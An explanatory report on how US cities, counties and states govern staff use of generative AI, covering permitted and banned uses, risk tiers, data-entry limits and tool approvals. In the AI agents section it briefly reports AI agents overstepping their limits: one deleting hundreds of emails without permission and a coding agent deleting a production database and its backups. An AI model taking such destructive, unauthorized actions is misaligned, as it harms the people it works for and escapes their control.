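# What Local Government Generative AI Policies Reveal About Practical AI Governance

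## What are these policies, and how many governments have one?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, that produces text, images, audio or code on request. Since 2023, American cities, counties and states have written rules for how their own employees may use it. The rules cover which tools employees may use, what information they may enter, when they must tell readers that AI helped, and who is responsible for mistakes. Some of these documents only give advice, while others allow an employee to be fired for a violation.

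Local government staff mostly use AI for ordinary office work. In Boston's spring 2025 workforce survey, 60% of those surveyed used AI at least once a week, mainly to draft memos and proofread emails, with some data analysis and coding, according to Route Fifty's *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*. County staff who answered the New York State Association of Counties' *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026) listed much the same tasks, plus research and policy development. A few departments also use AI to make videos and images. One in Boston made a 20-second video about trash disposal with roughly $30 of Google credits, after being quoted about $20,000 for conventional filming. *'It's not foolproof'* (Berlin, 2026) reports that the small Missouri town of Centralia posted a flyer with AI-altered images to promote a public meeting.

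Staff may use consumer or enterprise versions of these tools. A consumer tool is a free or individually bought service on the vendor's standard terms, such as a personal ChatGPT account. An enterprise tool is one the government buys under its own contract, which usually limits what the vendor may do with the data. The difference matters to officials in Lexington, Kentucky, where employees may use Microsoft Copilot but not ChatGPT or Gemini. The city budgeted for Copilot in 2025, and WEKU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the purchase prompted a city-wide policy, in use since that October. A city official told the council that Lexington's version has stronger privacy and security protections, and that the city can monitor activity on its own devices and accounts, according to a news story that ArcaMax reprinted.

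The choice of tool also determines who holds the record of the conversation. The Coates' Canons guide *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, explains that the log from a free chatbot may exist only in a browser's temporary storage or in the employee's personal account, where the government cannot easily access it. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed officials in small Pennsylvania municipalities and found that more than half had an enterprise tool at work, and more than a quarter were also using free personal accounts for work tasks.

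### Guideline, policy, ordinance

A guideline is advice to staff. A policy is a binding internal rule, and staff can be disciplined for breaking it. An ordinance is a law that a council passes, so only the council can change it.

*State and Local Government Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policies* (2023), from the legal publisher Practical Law, summarizes the earliest documents, including ones Boston and Seattle issued that spring. Boston's were interim guidelines, which the city expected to replace later with policies and standards. Seattle's interim policy is stricter. The city's chief technology officer enforces it, and employees who ignore it may face disciplinary action. In Lebanon, New Hampshire, a breach can lead to dismissal, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control*. San Francisco passed an ordinance in 2024 that is narrower than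 a policy on chatbot use. It requires city agencies to report the AI products they use, and those products' potential impacts, to a central repository.

Councils rarely legislate on how employees may use chatbots, partly because laws are slow to change. "Policy is harder to change," Lebanon's chief innovation and AI officer, Melanie McDonough, told Route Fifty, whereas a city can revise guidelines as soon as it notices a product feature with too little protection. A council can also vote on rules without passing an ordinance. The councils of Centralia and of Palm Desert, California, both voted in autumn 2026 on rules for their own administrations. Baltimore used an executive order, which binds city staff without a council vote.

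Two older bodies of law apply even if a government has no AI policy. Public records laws let people request documents that officials make or receive while doing public business, unless an exemption applies. According to Coates' Canons, North Carolina's law covers both what an employee types into a chatbot for work and the chatbot's response.

Purchasing rules typically require competitive bids or a contract review above a certain price, and they apply to AI much as they do to other purchases. A free chatbot or a cheap subscription can fall below that price, so an employee may start using one before anybody in purchasing or IT has read its terms. The town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, addresses this by putting even free AI services through its normal software procedure.

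Almost none of these documents regulate private companies. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) found one clear exception among 24 documents from major cities, New York City's Local Law 144, which applies to employers and employment agencies. Seattle's AI Policy covers vendors and contractors only when they provide city services or act on the city's behalf.

### From Boston to Palm Desert

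Boston is usually credited with the first policy, though its release date is unclear. Practical Law dates Boston's guidelines to 18 March 2023, a month before Seattle's interim policy of 18 April. Route Fifty puts their release in May, which would make Seattle's policy the earlier one. The May date is probably more accurate, because Route Fifty interviewed Boston's chief innovation officer.

Tempe, Arizona, released a policy about a month after Boston did. San José published guidelines on 20 July, the state of Kansas adopted a policy on 25 July, and Washington State issued interim guidelines on 8 August. Lebanon's policy came out in December. By the end of 2023, a city looking for a model could choose between advisory and binding policies, and between city and state ones.

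Over the next two years, some governments revised their policies and others started developing one. In spring 2025, San José updated its guidelines to tell staff to limit the environmental impact of their generative AI use, for instance by asking for shorter answers, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption*. At about the same time, San Diego County's supervisors told officials to start developing a policy. Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, adopted a broader AI policy for state agencies in 2025. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a reference page for Washington's local officials, still lists the 2023 guidelines alongside it.

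By 2026, cities less known for technology were also working on policies, as were some that might have been expected to start sooner. Berkeley had no citywide guidelines in January 2026, when O'Keefe (2026) asked the city manager, in the council item *Citywide Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, to study other California cities' policies and write some. Culver City's numbered administrative policy took effect on 13 March (Culver City, 2026). The council in Eureka, on California's north coast, has also voted unanimously for a staff policy, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Council Roundup*.

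The Board of Aldermen in Centralia, Missouri, approved its rules on 21 September, along with a form that staff must sign (Hayes, 2026, *Centralia puts guardrails on city staff using generative artificial intelligence*). That same week, Missouri's Cole County was still drafting its guidelines (Andre, 2026, *Cole County developing guidelines for employee use of artificial intelligence*). Palm Desert's council voted 5–0 on 8 October for a policy that sorts AI uses into low, moderate and high risk and sets oversight by risk level (Makinen, 2026, *Palm Desert City Council passes new AI policy*). Los Angeles County's supervisors approved a policy on 17 November, after both small cities (*LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy*, 2026).

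Side by side, the main documents differ in legal force as much as in age.

| Issuer | Date | Document and legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Boston | March or May 2023 | Interim guidelines; the city was planning an update in 2025 | Practical Law; Route Fifty |
| City of Seattle | 18 April 2023 | Interim policy, binding; the city now also has a general AI Policy | Practical Law; Liu |
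| City of San José | 20 July 2023, revised spring 2025 | Guidelines | Practical Law; Route Fifty |
| Washington State | 8 August 2023; 2025 | Interim guidelines; later an AI policy for state agencies | Practical Law; MRSC |
| City of Baltimore | 2024 | Executive order, binding on city staff | Route Fifty |
| City and County of San Francisco | 2024 | Ordinance on reporting AI products; separate generative AI guidelines for staff | Route Fifty; Coates' Canons |
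| San Diego County Board of Supervisors | April 2025 | Instruction to officials to develop a policy | Route Fifty |
| Metropolitan Government of Nashville and Davidson County | By April 2026 | Policy | Liu |
| City of Long Beach | By April 2026 | Policy | Liu |
| State of New Jersey | By September 2026 | Policy for state employees | Coates' Canons |
| Centralia Board of Aldermen | 21 September 2026 | Policy, with a form staff must sign | Hayes |
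| Palm Desert City Council | 8 October 2026 | Policy with risk tiers | Makinen |

### Two surveys of the texts

Researchers have compared documents like these at least twice. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on digital rights, analyzed public-facing documents from 21 cities and counties. Its summary, republished in Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, lists five common trends. The documents draw on guidance from federal, state and other local governments; stress that AI use must comply with existing law; identify and try to reduce risks such as bias, unreliable output and weak privacy; favor public transparency about AI use; and call for accountability and human oversight in decisions that involve AI. According to Route Fifty, 14 of the 21 frameworks made staff ultimately responsible for appropriate use, and at least a dozen addressed when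 staff should disclose their use of AI.

The other comparison, Liu's, was published in April 2026 by Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) and covers 24 publicly available documents, all from major cities. Liu also found broad agreement on principles such as transparency, accountability, fairness and safety, but paid more attention to how the documents differ. In Spokane, transparency means that an AI system and its data sources are understandable and documented. San José's definition also includes telling the public what a system is for. Only seven of the 24 documents name any prohibited use.

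Both samples include only what governments chose to publish, so they miss internal memos, even one that binds every employee in a county. Liu calls the analysis preliminary and warns that it is not comprehensive and probably underrepresents smaller municipalities. Neither comparison shows what employees do once a policy exists.

CDT found that localities had largely built their policies from borrowed language, including templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José launched. The Coates' Canons guide also describes this borrowing, including shared terms that seem impractical or illogical. Because some of the agreement probably comes from copying, 21 documents agreeing on five themes is weaker evidence than 21 governments reaching the same view separately.

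### How many governments have one?

A 2025 Route Fifty article reported that only 21 of roughly 22,000 American cities and counties have a public AI use policy, a figure it attributes to CDT. The article covered a report by Hillary Ronen, a former San Francisco supervisor, for the Local Progress Impact Lab and the AI Now Institute.

CDT's own summary gives no national total. According to the summary, the researchers "analyzed public-facing policy documents from 21 cities and counties", which describes a sample. Nothing in it suggests that they searched the other 22,000 and found no policies. The article, or Ronen before it, may have mistaken the sample size for a national count. If 21 were the national count, fewer than 0.1% of cities and counties would have a policy.

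*Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024), a survey by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), is a better starting point. It ran in April and May 2024 and drew 635 responses, mostly from chief administrators. Of the 619 who answered the relevant question, 9.0%, or about 56 governments, had an organization-wide policy or strategy for AI, a year before CDT's analysis. The question did not ask whether the policy was public, so the result doesn't strictly rule out the press figure of 21, but it makes that figure very hard to believe as a national count. Only 0.6%, about four governments, had a resolution on AI from their governing body. This suggests that public votes like those in Centralia and Palm Desert were unusual, and that most early rules came from administrators.

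ICMA's sample is skewed too, with communities of 5,000 to 24,999 residents making up 41% of it and those under 2,500 only 10%. Managers interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond, although nearly half of respondents called AI a low priority.

*How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), written for the National League of Cities in May 2026, still gives the same 9% in the present tense. It also reports that 10% of governments have assigned AI personnel, which matches ICMA's 2024 result. Its third figure, that 38% of local technology leaders say they are unprepared, matches the headline of American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?*, which reported an earlier survey. These look like 2024 numbers carried forward, and they should not count as evidence that adoption stood still for two years.

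Newer regional evidence suggests a higher share. NYSAC surveyed 299 employees from 29 New York counties in December 2025 and January 2026, and reported that 18 of the counties had AI policies. Counties that answer an AI survey are probably more interested in AI than the rest. But even if no county outside the survey had a policy, 18 of the state's 62 counties would be 29%, about three times ICMA's national figure.

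Silva and colleagues surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, yet a majority had no policy on it, and more than half of those without one said it would be valuable. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and self-selected. It also leaves out the smallest places, and nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York, a large share of them from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many of those governments already use consumer AI tools.

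The share of all local governments, including the thousands of small ones, that have a policy in late 2026 is probably well above 9% but below half. No recent national survey narrows that range.

Even a legal requirement does not guarantee that a local government has a policy. Arkansas's Act 848, passed in 2025, requires public entities, including counties, municipalities and school districts, to adopt formal AI policies. By May 2026, only one county had passed one, using a template from the state's association of counties (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, *Arkansas County Government Implementation of Act 848 AI Policy*, 2026). Little Rock, the capital, has also adopted a policy, under which a committee led by its IT department approves tools before departments use them (City of Little Rock, *City Adopts New AI Acceptable Use Policy*).

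## What may staff use generative AI for, and what is forbidden?

Most of these policies let staff use generative AI for office work they already do with it, such as drafting and summarizing. They differ more in how they set limits. Some give examples and leave the rest to employees' judgment, while others list forbidden uses, sort uses by risk, or require staff to ask first. Many governments combine these methods.

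### Permitted uses

In Cortez, Colorado, employees may use AI to draft internal memos and reports, brainstorm ideas and policy options, translate, and correct grammar, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. The city based its policy on those of Boulder County, San José, Boston, Seattle and Washington State, so its list of permitted uses is probably typical.

The original text of San José's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), which the city revised in spring 2025, similarly puts internal messages, internal documentation and idea generation in its least risky group. The city also suggests using ChatGPT to turn an outline into a draft council memorandum, so that staff can spend more time on the analysis. Staff must check the results against trustworthy sources, such as official city documents. Employees who get computer code from a chatbot also have to run and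 test it.

New Jersey's policy for state employees is more detailed. It describes six broad uses and lists dos and don'ts for each, according to Coates' Canons. An employee can look up a task instead of working out how a principle like fairness applies to it. By contrast, Metro Nashville's *Frequently Asked Questions* page offers examples as broad as "improving city services", which explains the government's aims but would not help an employee decide what is allowed.

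No set of examples can cover every task, so Sonoma County, California, tells staff that its examples are incomplete. Under the county's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations and Restrictions*, employees may use AI in similar ways if they enter only approved data and stay within the approved tool. Departments further define acceptable uses, and employees who are unsure can ask the county's Information Systems Department. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, though employees may well disagree about which uses are similar.

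Deadwood, South Dakota, is much more cautious. Its rule on *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* requires employees to get a supervisor's authorization before using any AI tools. The rule is easy to follow, but it leaves the supervisor to decide which uses are safe, and the supervisor may know no more about that than the employee.

Chapel Hill employees must get approval from the town's technology department before they create an account with a generative AI service or otherwise use one for work. The town requires this because nobody fully understands the risks to it yet, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Procedures* (2025).

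### Lists of bans

Seventeen of the 24 documents that Liu analyzed name no prohibited use. Existing law and the documents' general principles still limit what staff may do, but staff have no list of prohibited uses to check.

The other seven vary in how specific their bans are. Nashville prohibits "fully automated decisions that do not require any meaningful human oversight" if they may substantially affect residents. Long Beach even names individual products.

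San José's list is longer than Nashville's. It appears in the City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024), a binding policy separate from the guidelines, and it has five entries:

- **Emotion analysis**, which the city defines as using computer vision to sort people's facial and body movements into feelings such as happy or angry.
- **Social scoring**, or tracking and classifying people by their behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics.
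- **Real-time and covert biometric identification**, such as recognizing people by their faces without their knowledge.
- **Cognitive behavioral manipulation** of people or of specific vulnerable groups.
- **Fully automated decisions** that substantially affect people's rights or safety, with no meaningful human oversight.

Liu contrasts Nashville's broad statement with San José's detailed list, but the last item on San José's list is close to Nashville's whole ban. Still, Nashville's ban covers decisions that may substantially affect residents, while San José's covers only those that affect rights or safety. If software refused a family a place in a city childcare program, Nashville's ban would probably apply, but San José's might not.

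Other governments can easily borrow San José's approach. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) opens with almost the same objectives as the city's policy and also defines prohibited uses.

Most of San José's bans concern systems that a city would buy, such as cameras with facial recognition, rather than what an employee types into a chatbot. If an employee asks Copilot to sort complaint emails by how angry they sound, most people would call that emotion analysis, but the city's ban on emotion analysis probably does not apply because the task involves no computer vision. The employee can't be sure, though, because the city states that its list of bans is not exhaustive.

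Seattle has moved toward the same kind of list. Its October 2023 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* covered only software that can generate new content. The 2025 revision absorbs that policy and applies to AI in general, according to the city's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* page. Smart Cities Dive reported that the new policy bars emotion analysis, social scoring, integration with weapons systems and the use of AI without human oversight.

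Sanford (2025), in *Seattle Mayor Harrell announces new AI plan for city services*, instead describes the last of these as a ban on using AI for consequential decisions. A caseworker deciding who gets housing aid could consult AI under an oversight requirement but not under a ban. Government Technology reports that the city allows AI with oversight and prohibits a few uses entirely, which fits an oversight requirement better.

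Other cities have banned uses that are closer to everyday office work. According to Smart Cities Dive, San Francisco forbids deepfakes, meaning fake images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. Centralia's flyer with AI-altered images might break that rule if the images looked realistic enough.

Austin's council passed a resolution in April 2025 that requires human review of all AI use and protects city employees. Managers may not use AI to score workers' productivity or monitor their behavior unless a human supervisor reviews and verifies the results.

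### Bans that human review would not lift

Nashville's rule, like San José's on automated decisions, is a conditional ban that the city can lift by putting a person in charge of the decision. Some recent proposals would forbid certain uses outright.

In November 2026, councilors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, according to Benjamin Cortez's *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (2026). Some police agencies already use software linked to body-worn cameras that drafts officers' reports. A ban would stop officers from using these drafts even after checking them, which a rule requiring only human review would allow. Police reports may warrant stricter rules than other paperwork because they can influence whether prosecutors charge someone, and an officer reading a fluent draft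 may not notice that it includes a detail the camera never recorded.

*Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, by the research organization AI Now Institute, argues more broadly against relying on safeguards. The institute contends that algorithmic decision systems overwhelmingly reduce people's access to help such as healthcare and unemployment assistance, even when agencies follow the best available precautions, and that governments cannot always undo the damage. It therefore wants local governments to avoid these systems, especially in critical decisions. The argument is much stronger for software that scores or sorts people than for a chatbot that helps someone write a memo.

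North Adams, also in Massachusetts, is considering an ordinance too. Council President Ashley Shade spent more than a year on the language, combining pieces of other communities' ordinances, and told a committee that she could find nothing like it in the country, according to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*.

Portland, Oregon, may go further. *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (The Portland Focal, 2026) reports that an ordinance from council president Jamie Dunphy would pause new AI contracts for a year and limit how far the city can expand the AI it already uses. That would affect software that Portland police are testing to find child sexual abuse material on suspects' devices. The pause could block a carefully reviewed purchase, but it would not by itself stop employees from using free chatbots, where use is least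 controlled.

### Do risk tiers tell staff what they may do?

In Palm Desert, a use's risk tier (low, moderate or high) determines how much oversight it receives, Makinen reported. KESQ's *Palm Desert City Council to consider adopting AI policy for city work* (2026), published two days before the vote, described a proposal that would let staff, interns and volunteers use city-approved tools for routine work. Dripping Springs, Texas, uses plainer language in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025), which separates regular AI from risky AI and requires extra care, review and approval for uses that affect things such as housing or benefits.

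Coates' Canons doubts that such labels are enough for staff. They may help employees understand how risky a use is, but without further guidance employees still can't tell whether high-risk uses are always forbidden, what extra precautions medium-risk uses need, or whether low-risk uses are fine with any tool.

San José's 2023 guidelines are better than this criticism suggests. They allow high-risk uses, but with more checking. If the AI's output feeds into a process that could change someone's rights, freedoms or access to services, several people should thoroughly review it before anyone finalizes a document or acts on it. Staff still have to fact-check mid-risk work, such as an internal message, but it does not need several reviewers. The top tier covers uses the city prohibits, including any that could reasonably lead it to infringe someone's intellectual property.

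However, San José uses the same risk labels on two scales, one for the information an employee enters and one for the harm that could follow from relying on the output. Employees must keep high-risk information out of generative AI entirely until the city has a private tool with approved security, but they may go ahead with a high-risk use if enough colleagues review it. Neither scale has a low tier, so even brainstorming counts as mid-risk.

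San Rafael, California, avoids part of the problem because employees do not assign the risk tiers. Under its *AI Use Policy* (2025), the digital service director decides whether a technology is low, medium or high risk. The director approves low-risk technology and involves the city clerk, the risk manager and the assistant city managers in medium- and high-risk requests.

The weakness of San Rafael's approach is that it assigns risk tiers to technologies rather than tasks. Staff could use a chatbot that the director approved as low risk for writing emails to rank job applicants, which is much riskier. The city would need a separate rule about tasks to prevent that.

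The criticism is valid for labels alone, but much less so for tiers that come with instructions. Palm Desert's tiers will help employees only if the city explains what each level of oversight requires of them, ideally with examples from their own departments.

Someone also has to decide which uses belong in which tier, and the Coates' Canons guide argues that it should be people who know the local circumstances. In the guide's example, ChatGPT was asked to write a policy for a North Carolina local government and produced a draft that had 28 sections and included risk levels for various uses.

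### One task under three documents

Suppose a clerk in a city planning office wants a chatbot to summarize permit applications and recommend which ones to approve. If that works well, the office might later let the software approve or refuse applications without a clerk. The table shows how San José's two documents and Nashville's ban would apply to these uses.

| Step | City of San José's guidelines (2023 text) | City of San José's AI policy (2024) | Nashville's ban, as Liu quotes it |
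|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize applications | The clerk may do this after removing personal details, and several people should review the result | The clerk may do this, but the system needs an AI review | The ban does not apply |
| Recommend which to approve | Same as above | Same as above | The ban does not apply if an official makes the decision |
| Approve or refuse with no person involved | This conflicts with the rule on review by several people | The city prohibits this if it substantially affects rights or safety | Metro prohibits this if it may substantially affect residents |

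The guidelines are the most useful to the clerk at the start. A permit controls what people may do with their property, so the clerk's plan very likely counts as high risk, and the guidelines specify who has to check the work and when. They also strictly limit what the clerk may enter, because they treat a full name as high-risk information.

The 2024 policy is clearest about recommendations. It defines an AI system as software that automatically generates outputs, including recommendations, that add to or replace human decision-making, so it covers the clerk's plan. The system therefore needs an AI review, which the city's digital privacy officer coordinates. If the review finds a high potential risk, the city aims to involve residents in reviewing and deploying the system, according to a City of San José document on governance roles. The policy does not specify whether the clerk needs a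 new review to use an already approved chatbot for a new task, and it leaves the details of reviews to a separate AI Handbook.

Nashville's ban matters most at the final step. Metro Nashville's *Artificial Intelligence* page also describes a risk-based assessment process, so the earlier steps may still get some scrutiny. The ban is hard to apply when a clerk receives 50 recommendations and accepts them all in ten minutes. A person has made each decision, but the oversight was probably not meaningful. San José's policy also uses the word "meaningful" but does not include it in its definitions.

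CCG, the consolidated government of Columbus, Georgia, forbids automated tools from taking adverse employment, legal or financial actions without human oversight. Automatically refusing a building permit could break that rule, but automatically approving one would not, even if the building turned out to be unsafe. However, CCG also forbids using AI to generate official records or documents without human oversight, which would probably cover the permit itself.

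Coates' Canons has the most direct wording for a clerk who handles permits. It suggests that a government might forbid employees from using AI to make final decisions about a permit or application without human review. Because this rule mentions permits explicitly, employees wouldn't have to work out whether a permit affects someone's rights.

### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions instead of only returning text. It might sort an inbox, schedule appointments or update a database with little supervision. A rule that staff must review AI output before using it works poorly for an agent, because the agent may act before anyone sees a result.

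Coates' Canons describes two incidents from 2026. In February, a Meta employee reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of her emails without permission. In April, the Guardian reported that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted a company's production database and its backups in under nine seconds.

San José wrote its 2023 guidelines for employees who type a prompt into a tool like ChatGPT, then read and correct the response. Seattle's 2023 policy was similarly limited to software that generates content, but the 2025 revision is broader. Chapel Hill's newer procedures are also about generative AI, but the town's approval rule could still apply to an AI agent because employees need permission before they sign up for the service.

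San José's 2024 policy covers most agents without singling them out, because its definition of a system includes software that makes decisions in place of people. These agents would therefore need an AI review. The policy's list of bans would help less, because an agent could delete all of a department's email without breaking any of them. Metro Nashville's *Artificial Intelligence -AI- and Generative Artificial Intelligence -GenAI- Policy* probably covers agents too, since it applies to both AI in general and generative AI, and Nashville describes it as technology-agnostic.

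Eureka, California, updated the definitions of agentic AI and other kinds of AI in its revised policy, according to Government Technology. The city's finance director, Lane Millar, said the policy was largely modeled on Sonoma County's. Millar's agenda summary for the council, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, describes the policy as an addition to the city's existing rules, which would still apply to whatever an employee does with an agent.

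A definition does not tell staff which actions an agent may take. Sonoma County's requirement that its technology department approve all integrations may do more in practice to control agents, because an agent can't do much until someone connects it to an email account or a database. Coates' Canons similarly suggests that governments decide whether staff may run agents on government devices at all, limit what those agents may do, and have IT staff vet the tools first.

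Vetting a tool once may not be enough, because a vendor can add agent features to a chatbot the city has already approved. Staff could then start using an agent that nobody has reviewed. Coates' Canons advises governments to revisit their policies at least once a year and to ask each time what new capabilities the tools have gained.

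## What information may staff enter, and into which tools?

Almost every policy lets employees use AI to summarize a complaint, but the complaint may contain a resident's medical history. Most governments therefore limit what information staff may enter as well as which tasks they may use AI for, and the limits often depend on the tool.

### What can happen to the information

The City of San José, in the 2025 version of its guidelines, warns staff about the information they enter into generative AI tools. Someone may request it under public records law, the company behind the tool may be able to view and use it, and a data breach may expose it unencrypted.

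The League of Minnesota Cities, in guidance it updated in October 2026, warns that an AI service usually keeps a copy of what people enter and uses it to improve the system. It tells cities to assume that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini will retain their data. Retention and training are separate risks, because a vendor can promise not to train on a prompt and still store it. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tells staff that Copilot's models will not train on their data if they log in with a city account, but that promise alone does not limit how long Microsoft keeps the data.

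Some information is confidential by law, so entering it into an AI tool can be a violation even if nobody misuses it. Coates' Canons gives examples from North Carolina, including personnel files, social services records, communicable disease information and health information covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The Minnesota league's examples include criminal justice information, federal tax information and Social Security numbers. The league warns that uploading such data to an AI platform could count as a data breach, and that violations can bring civil or criminal penalties.

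Dykema, in *The Minnesota Government Data Practices Act in the Age of AI*, advises cities to keep privileged attorney-client material, surveillance footage, technical specifications and details of IT systems out of AI tools. Eureka's council went beyond confidentiality by requiring written consent before staff upload images of people or artists' work, according to Government Technology.

Much of the data a city holds is public. Minnesota law presumes that government data is public unless another law classifies it differently, so an employee who uploads a published budget reveals nothing. Documents that mix public and private data are harder to handle. A spreadsheet of building permits may be almost entirely public but include one applicant's private phone number, which the employee has to notice before uploading the file.

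### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest rule is a general ban on entering confidential information into public tools. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told staff never to enter sensitive information into public tools like ChatGPT, and the City of Long Beach had a similar rule in its first interim guidance. Deadwood's one-paragraph rule, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, bars staff from entering confidential, sensitive or personally identifiable information into a tool unless the city has specifically approved that tool for secure use.

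A general ban on entering sensitive information is easy to remember, but employees have to work out for themselves what counts as sensitive. Coates' Canons recommends listing specific examples of confidential information that staff handle. Even with examples, employees can misjudge the tool, because the same product can be safe or unsafe depending on the login. The State of Hawaii's *GenAI Assistant Technologies Usage Guidelines* (2025) tell staff to sign in to Copilot with a work account for business tasks, check that a shield icon is visible, and stop if it isn't.

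Data classification, the second design, sorts information by sensitivity before anyone chooses a tool. The League of Minnesota Cities uses three levels:

- **Low risk** is data that state law defines as public and that the city intends to make available.
- **High risk** is highly sensitive or legally protected data, such as health information and bank account numbers.
- **Moderate risk** is everything else, including IP addresses, system security information and names that are not public.

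The league advises cities to enter only low-risk data, so moderate- and high-risk data are both off limits. In practice, this leaves employees with two categories, public and not public. This distinction is clearer than "sensitive", but it would rule out many useful tasks, such as summarizing a personnel investigation, even in a tool the city pays for. Dykema allows for some of these tasks, but says a city that wants to use nonpublic data should first consult its attorney and put contractual, technical and legal safeguards in place.

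San Francisco now uses the third design, which sets a limit for each approved tool. The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*, whose current text Government Technology dates to 8 July 2025, let staff use data up to Level 4 in Copilot Chat and in Snowflake, a data platform with AI features, but only up to Level 3 in ChatGPT Enterprise. Higher levels mean more sensitive data. Health information may go only into tools whose vendor has signed a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires from companies that handle such data for a health provider. Staff also need their department's approval.

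The table shows how the three designs treat the same material.

| Material | General ban (San Francisco, 2023) | Classification (League of Minnesota Cities) | Limits for each tool (San Francisco now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published council agenda | Any tool | Any AI service | Any approved tool; a consumer tool only with departmental approval |
| Employee's performance review | Not in a public tool | Keep out, unless the city attorney has approved safeguards | Depends on the data level, and only in an approved tool |
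| Clinic patient's record | Not in a public tool | Keep out, unless the city attorney has approved safeguards | Copilot Chat or Snowflake, with departmental approval |

San Francisco's design lets staff do the most useful work with sensitive data but is also the hardest to follow. Employees have to know how sensitive each document is and what each tool is approved to handle, and those limits may change when the city signs a new contract. The city tells staff to check with their departments, which will probably work only if someone there can answer quickly.

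San Francisco's rule for consumer tools is also inconsistent. Its short list of top guidelines prohibits staff from ever entering "sensitive or City data", while the detailed section prohibits only sensitive or protected data. Almost anything an employee works on could be City data, so under the stricter wording, an employee with permission to use a consumer tool could enter almost nothing from work.

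A small city without enterprise tools has little use for San Francisco's system, and the league's rule suits it better. But once a government has several contracts with different protections, one limit for every tool will be too loose for some or too strict for others.

### Everett and Bellingham

Rules about data do not determine which tools staff may use. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes two cities north of Seattle that took very different approaches to choosing tools.

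Everett had paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees who asked, while others used the free version, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The city then planned to limit staff to Microsoft Copilot unless they had a special exemption to use ChatGPT or another chatbot. Its IT director, Chris Fadden, said Copilot had far more safeguards. The government version runs on servers in the United States and works with the city's data and Office software. Copilot's basic chatbot used a model from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, so the reasons for switching were more about security and convenience than better answers.

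Bellingham encouraged staff to use Copilot but let them choose ChatGPT or another chatbot. Its IT director, Don Burdick, called this a "permissive approach" and argued that tight control was "not productive" because the industry was changing too fast. City training did tell employees not to enter confidential information.

Both cities had to redact some chat logs because staff had entered confidential information. Staff wrote those prompts before Everett's stricter, Copilot-only policy was final, so the redactions are not evidence that the policy failed.

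It is unclear whether either city adopted its policy. In August 2025, Everett expected its mayor to approve the policy within weeks, and Bellingham expected to adopt one by the end of the year. MRSC's list of local AI policies includes six Washington cities but neither of these two, though the list offers examples and may be incomplete. Whatcom County, which includes Bellingham, has had a generative AI policy since 2025, but it covers county employees.

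KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reported that the city had begun an independent investigation into an employee who used ChatGPT to write requirements for a utility billing contract. The employee asked for a requirement that would exclude a competitor "without explicitly saying so", and the chatbot's wording went into the final document. The city awarded the preferred vendor a five-year, $2.7 million contract. Rules about which tools staff may use protect data much better than they prevent misuse. A Copilot-only rule would not necessarily have prevented this, because the employee could have typed the same request into Copilot.

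Everett's approach seems to be the more common one in Washington. By March 2026, some local governments there had limited staff to Copilot for security reasons, according to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). Price probably helped too, since most local governments already subscribe to Microsoft 365, which includes Copilot at no extra cost.

### Approving accounts and banning products

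Chapel Hill's approval rule for new accounts also covers browser plug-ins and smartphone apps, and the town's current policy prohibits staff from subscribing to any AI program on their own. The rule does not need updating when a new chatbot appears, because every tool is off limits until the town approves it. But the department has to review every request, including trivial ones.

The 2023 version of the Town of Chapel Hill's policy did not require staff to get permission to use generative AI built into products the town had already approved. This spared them a lot of paperwork but left no check on AI features that vendors added later.

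Long Beach, in contrast, names specific products. It forbids the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and a list of AI meeting assistants, including Otter.ai and Read AI. It tells staff they can safely enter City information into Copilot Chat, which it groups with its enterprise Microsoft services, and considers this a major advantage over ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which it was still reviewing. A list of banned products gives employees an immediate answer about a tool like Otter.ai, but it doesn't cover new products, so it works best as an addition to an approval rule like Chapel Hill's.

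Some governments have moved from many tools to a few. Deschutes County, Oregon, let employees use approved third-party tools from August 2024. The county acquired GovAI, a chatbot for governments that is separate from the GovAI Coalition, and gained access to Copilot. Staff then proposed making those two the main platforms and phasing out tools the county does not manage, according to *Approval of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Updates*.

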